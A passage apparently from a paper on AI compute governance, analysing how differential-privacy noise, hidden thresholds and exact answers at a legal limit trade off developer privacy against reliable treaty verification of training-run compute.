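One defense against repeated questions is to draw the noise once for each threshold and give the same answer every time. Henzinger and Safavi explain that reusing a noisy result causes no further loss of privacy, so a verifier gains nothing by repeating a question. But a verifier could still ask about 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 × 10^27 FLOP and get fresh noise each time on practically the same question. The developer can prevent this by adding noise to its figure once and using that noisy figure for every threshold. At the earlier setting of 2.3 per factor of ten, a rival could then ask any number of questions and still have only about a 50% chance of guessing the run's compute to within a factor of two, compared with 60% from exact answers at the three powers of ten.

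For enforcement, fixed noise is worse than fresh noise because the errors are permanent. A run at twice the limit has a 25% chance of passing, and if it passes, it will pass every repeat of the check. The parties must also draw the noise after the run is complete, because a developer that knew its noise in advance would know how far it could exceed the limit and still pass.

Another option is to hide the threshold. The developer and the verifier each put a random number into a sealed device, which combines them into an offset that neither side knows. If the offset only ever lowers the threshold, the check can't miss a breach. Suppose the legal limit is 10^27 FLOP and the secret threshold lies somewhere between half the limit and the limit, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale. When a total that grows 14% a month first produces the answer "above", the verifier knows only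 that the total is between 5 × 10^26 and 1.14 × 10^27. If the verifier had known the threshold, it would have known the total to within 14%.

However, the noise causes more false alarms. A lawful total of 6 × 10^26 has a 26% chance of being above the secret threshold, so "above" can justify an inspection but not a penalty. The device also has to stop after one "above". As Lyu and colleagues show, adding noise only to the threshold protects an unbroken series of "below" answers, but not a mixture of "above" and "below". A verifier that could keep moving the threshold would find the total multiplied by an unknown but fixed factor. If the device used the same offset for two runs, the verifier could work out the exact ratio between their totals.

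The most convincing reply is to answer exactly at the legal limit and add noise everywhere else. The distance-based definition permits this because, as Chatzikokolakis and colleagues note, the distance between two secrets can be infinite, in which case the answers may distinguish them completely. Here, any figure above the limit is infinitely far from any below it, while figures on the same side keep their ordinary distance. Suppose the limit is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the treaty body also wants early warnings at 10^26 and 2 × 10^26. It gets an exact answer about the limit and noisy answers about the other two. No accusation depends on a noisy answer, and a false warning leads only to an unnecessary inquiry.

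Noise can't hide which side of the limit the developer is on, or the date on which a growing total crosses it, without also hiding breaches. It can make warning thresholds less revealing, but only if the verifier can tolerate wrong warnings.

Noise is also less useful for statistics about AI developers than for surveys. At ε = 1, randomised response estimates the share of "yes" answers with a standard error of three percentage points for 1,000 survey respondents, but 15 points for 40 developers. A treaty body estimating how many of the 40 had passed a warning threshold would typically be wrong by about six developers.
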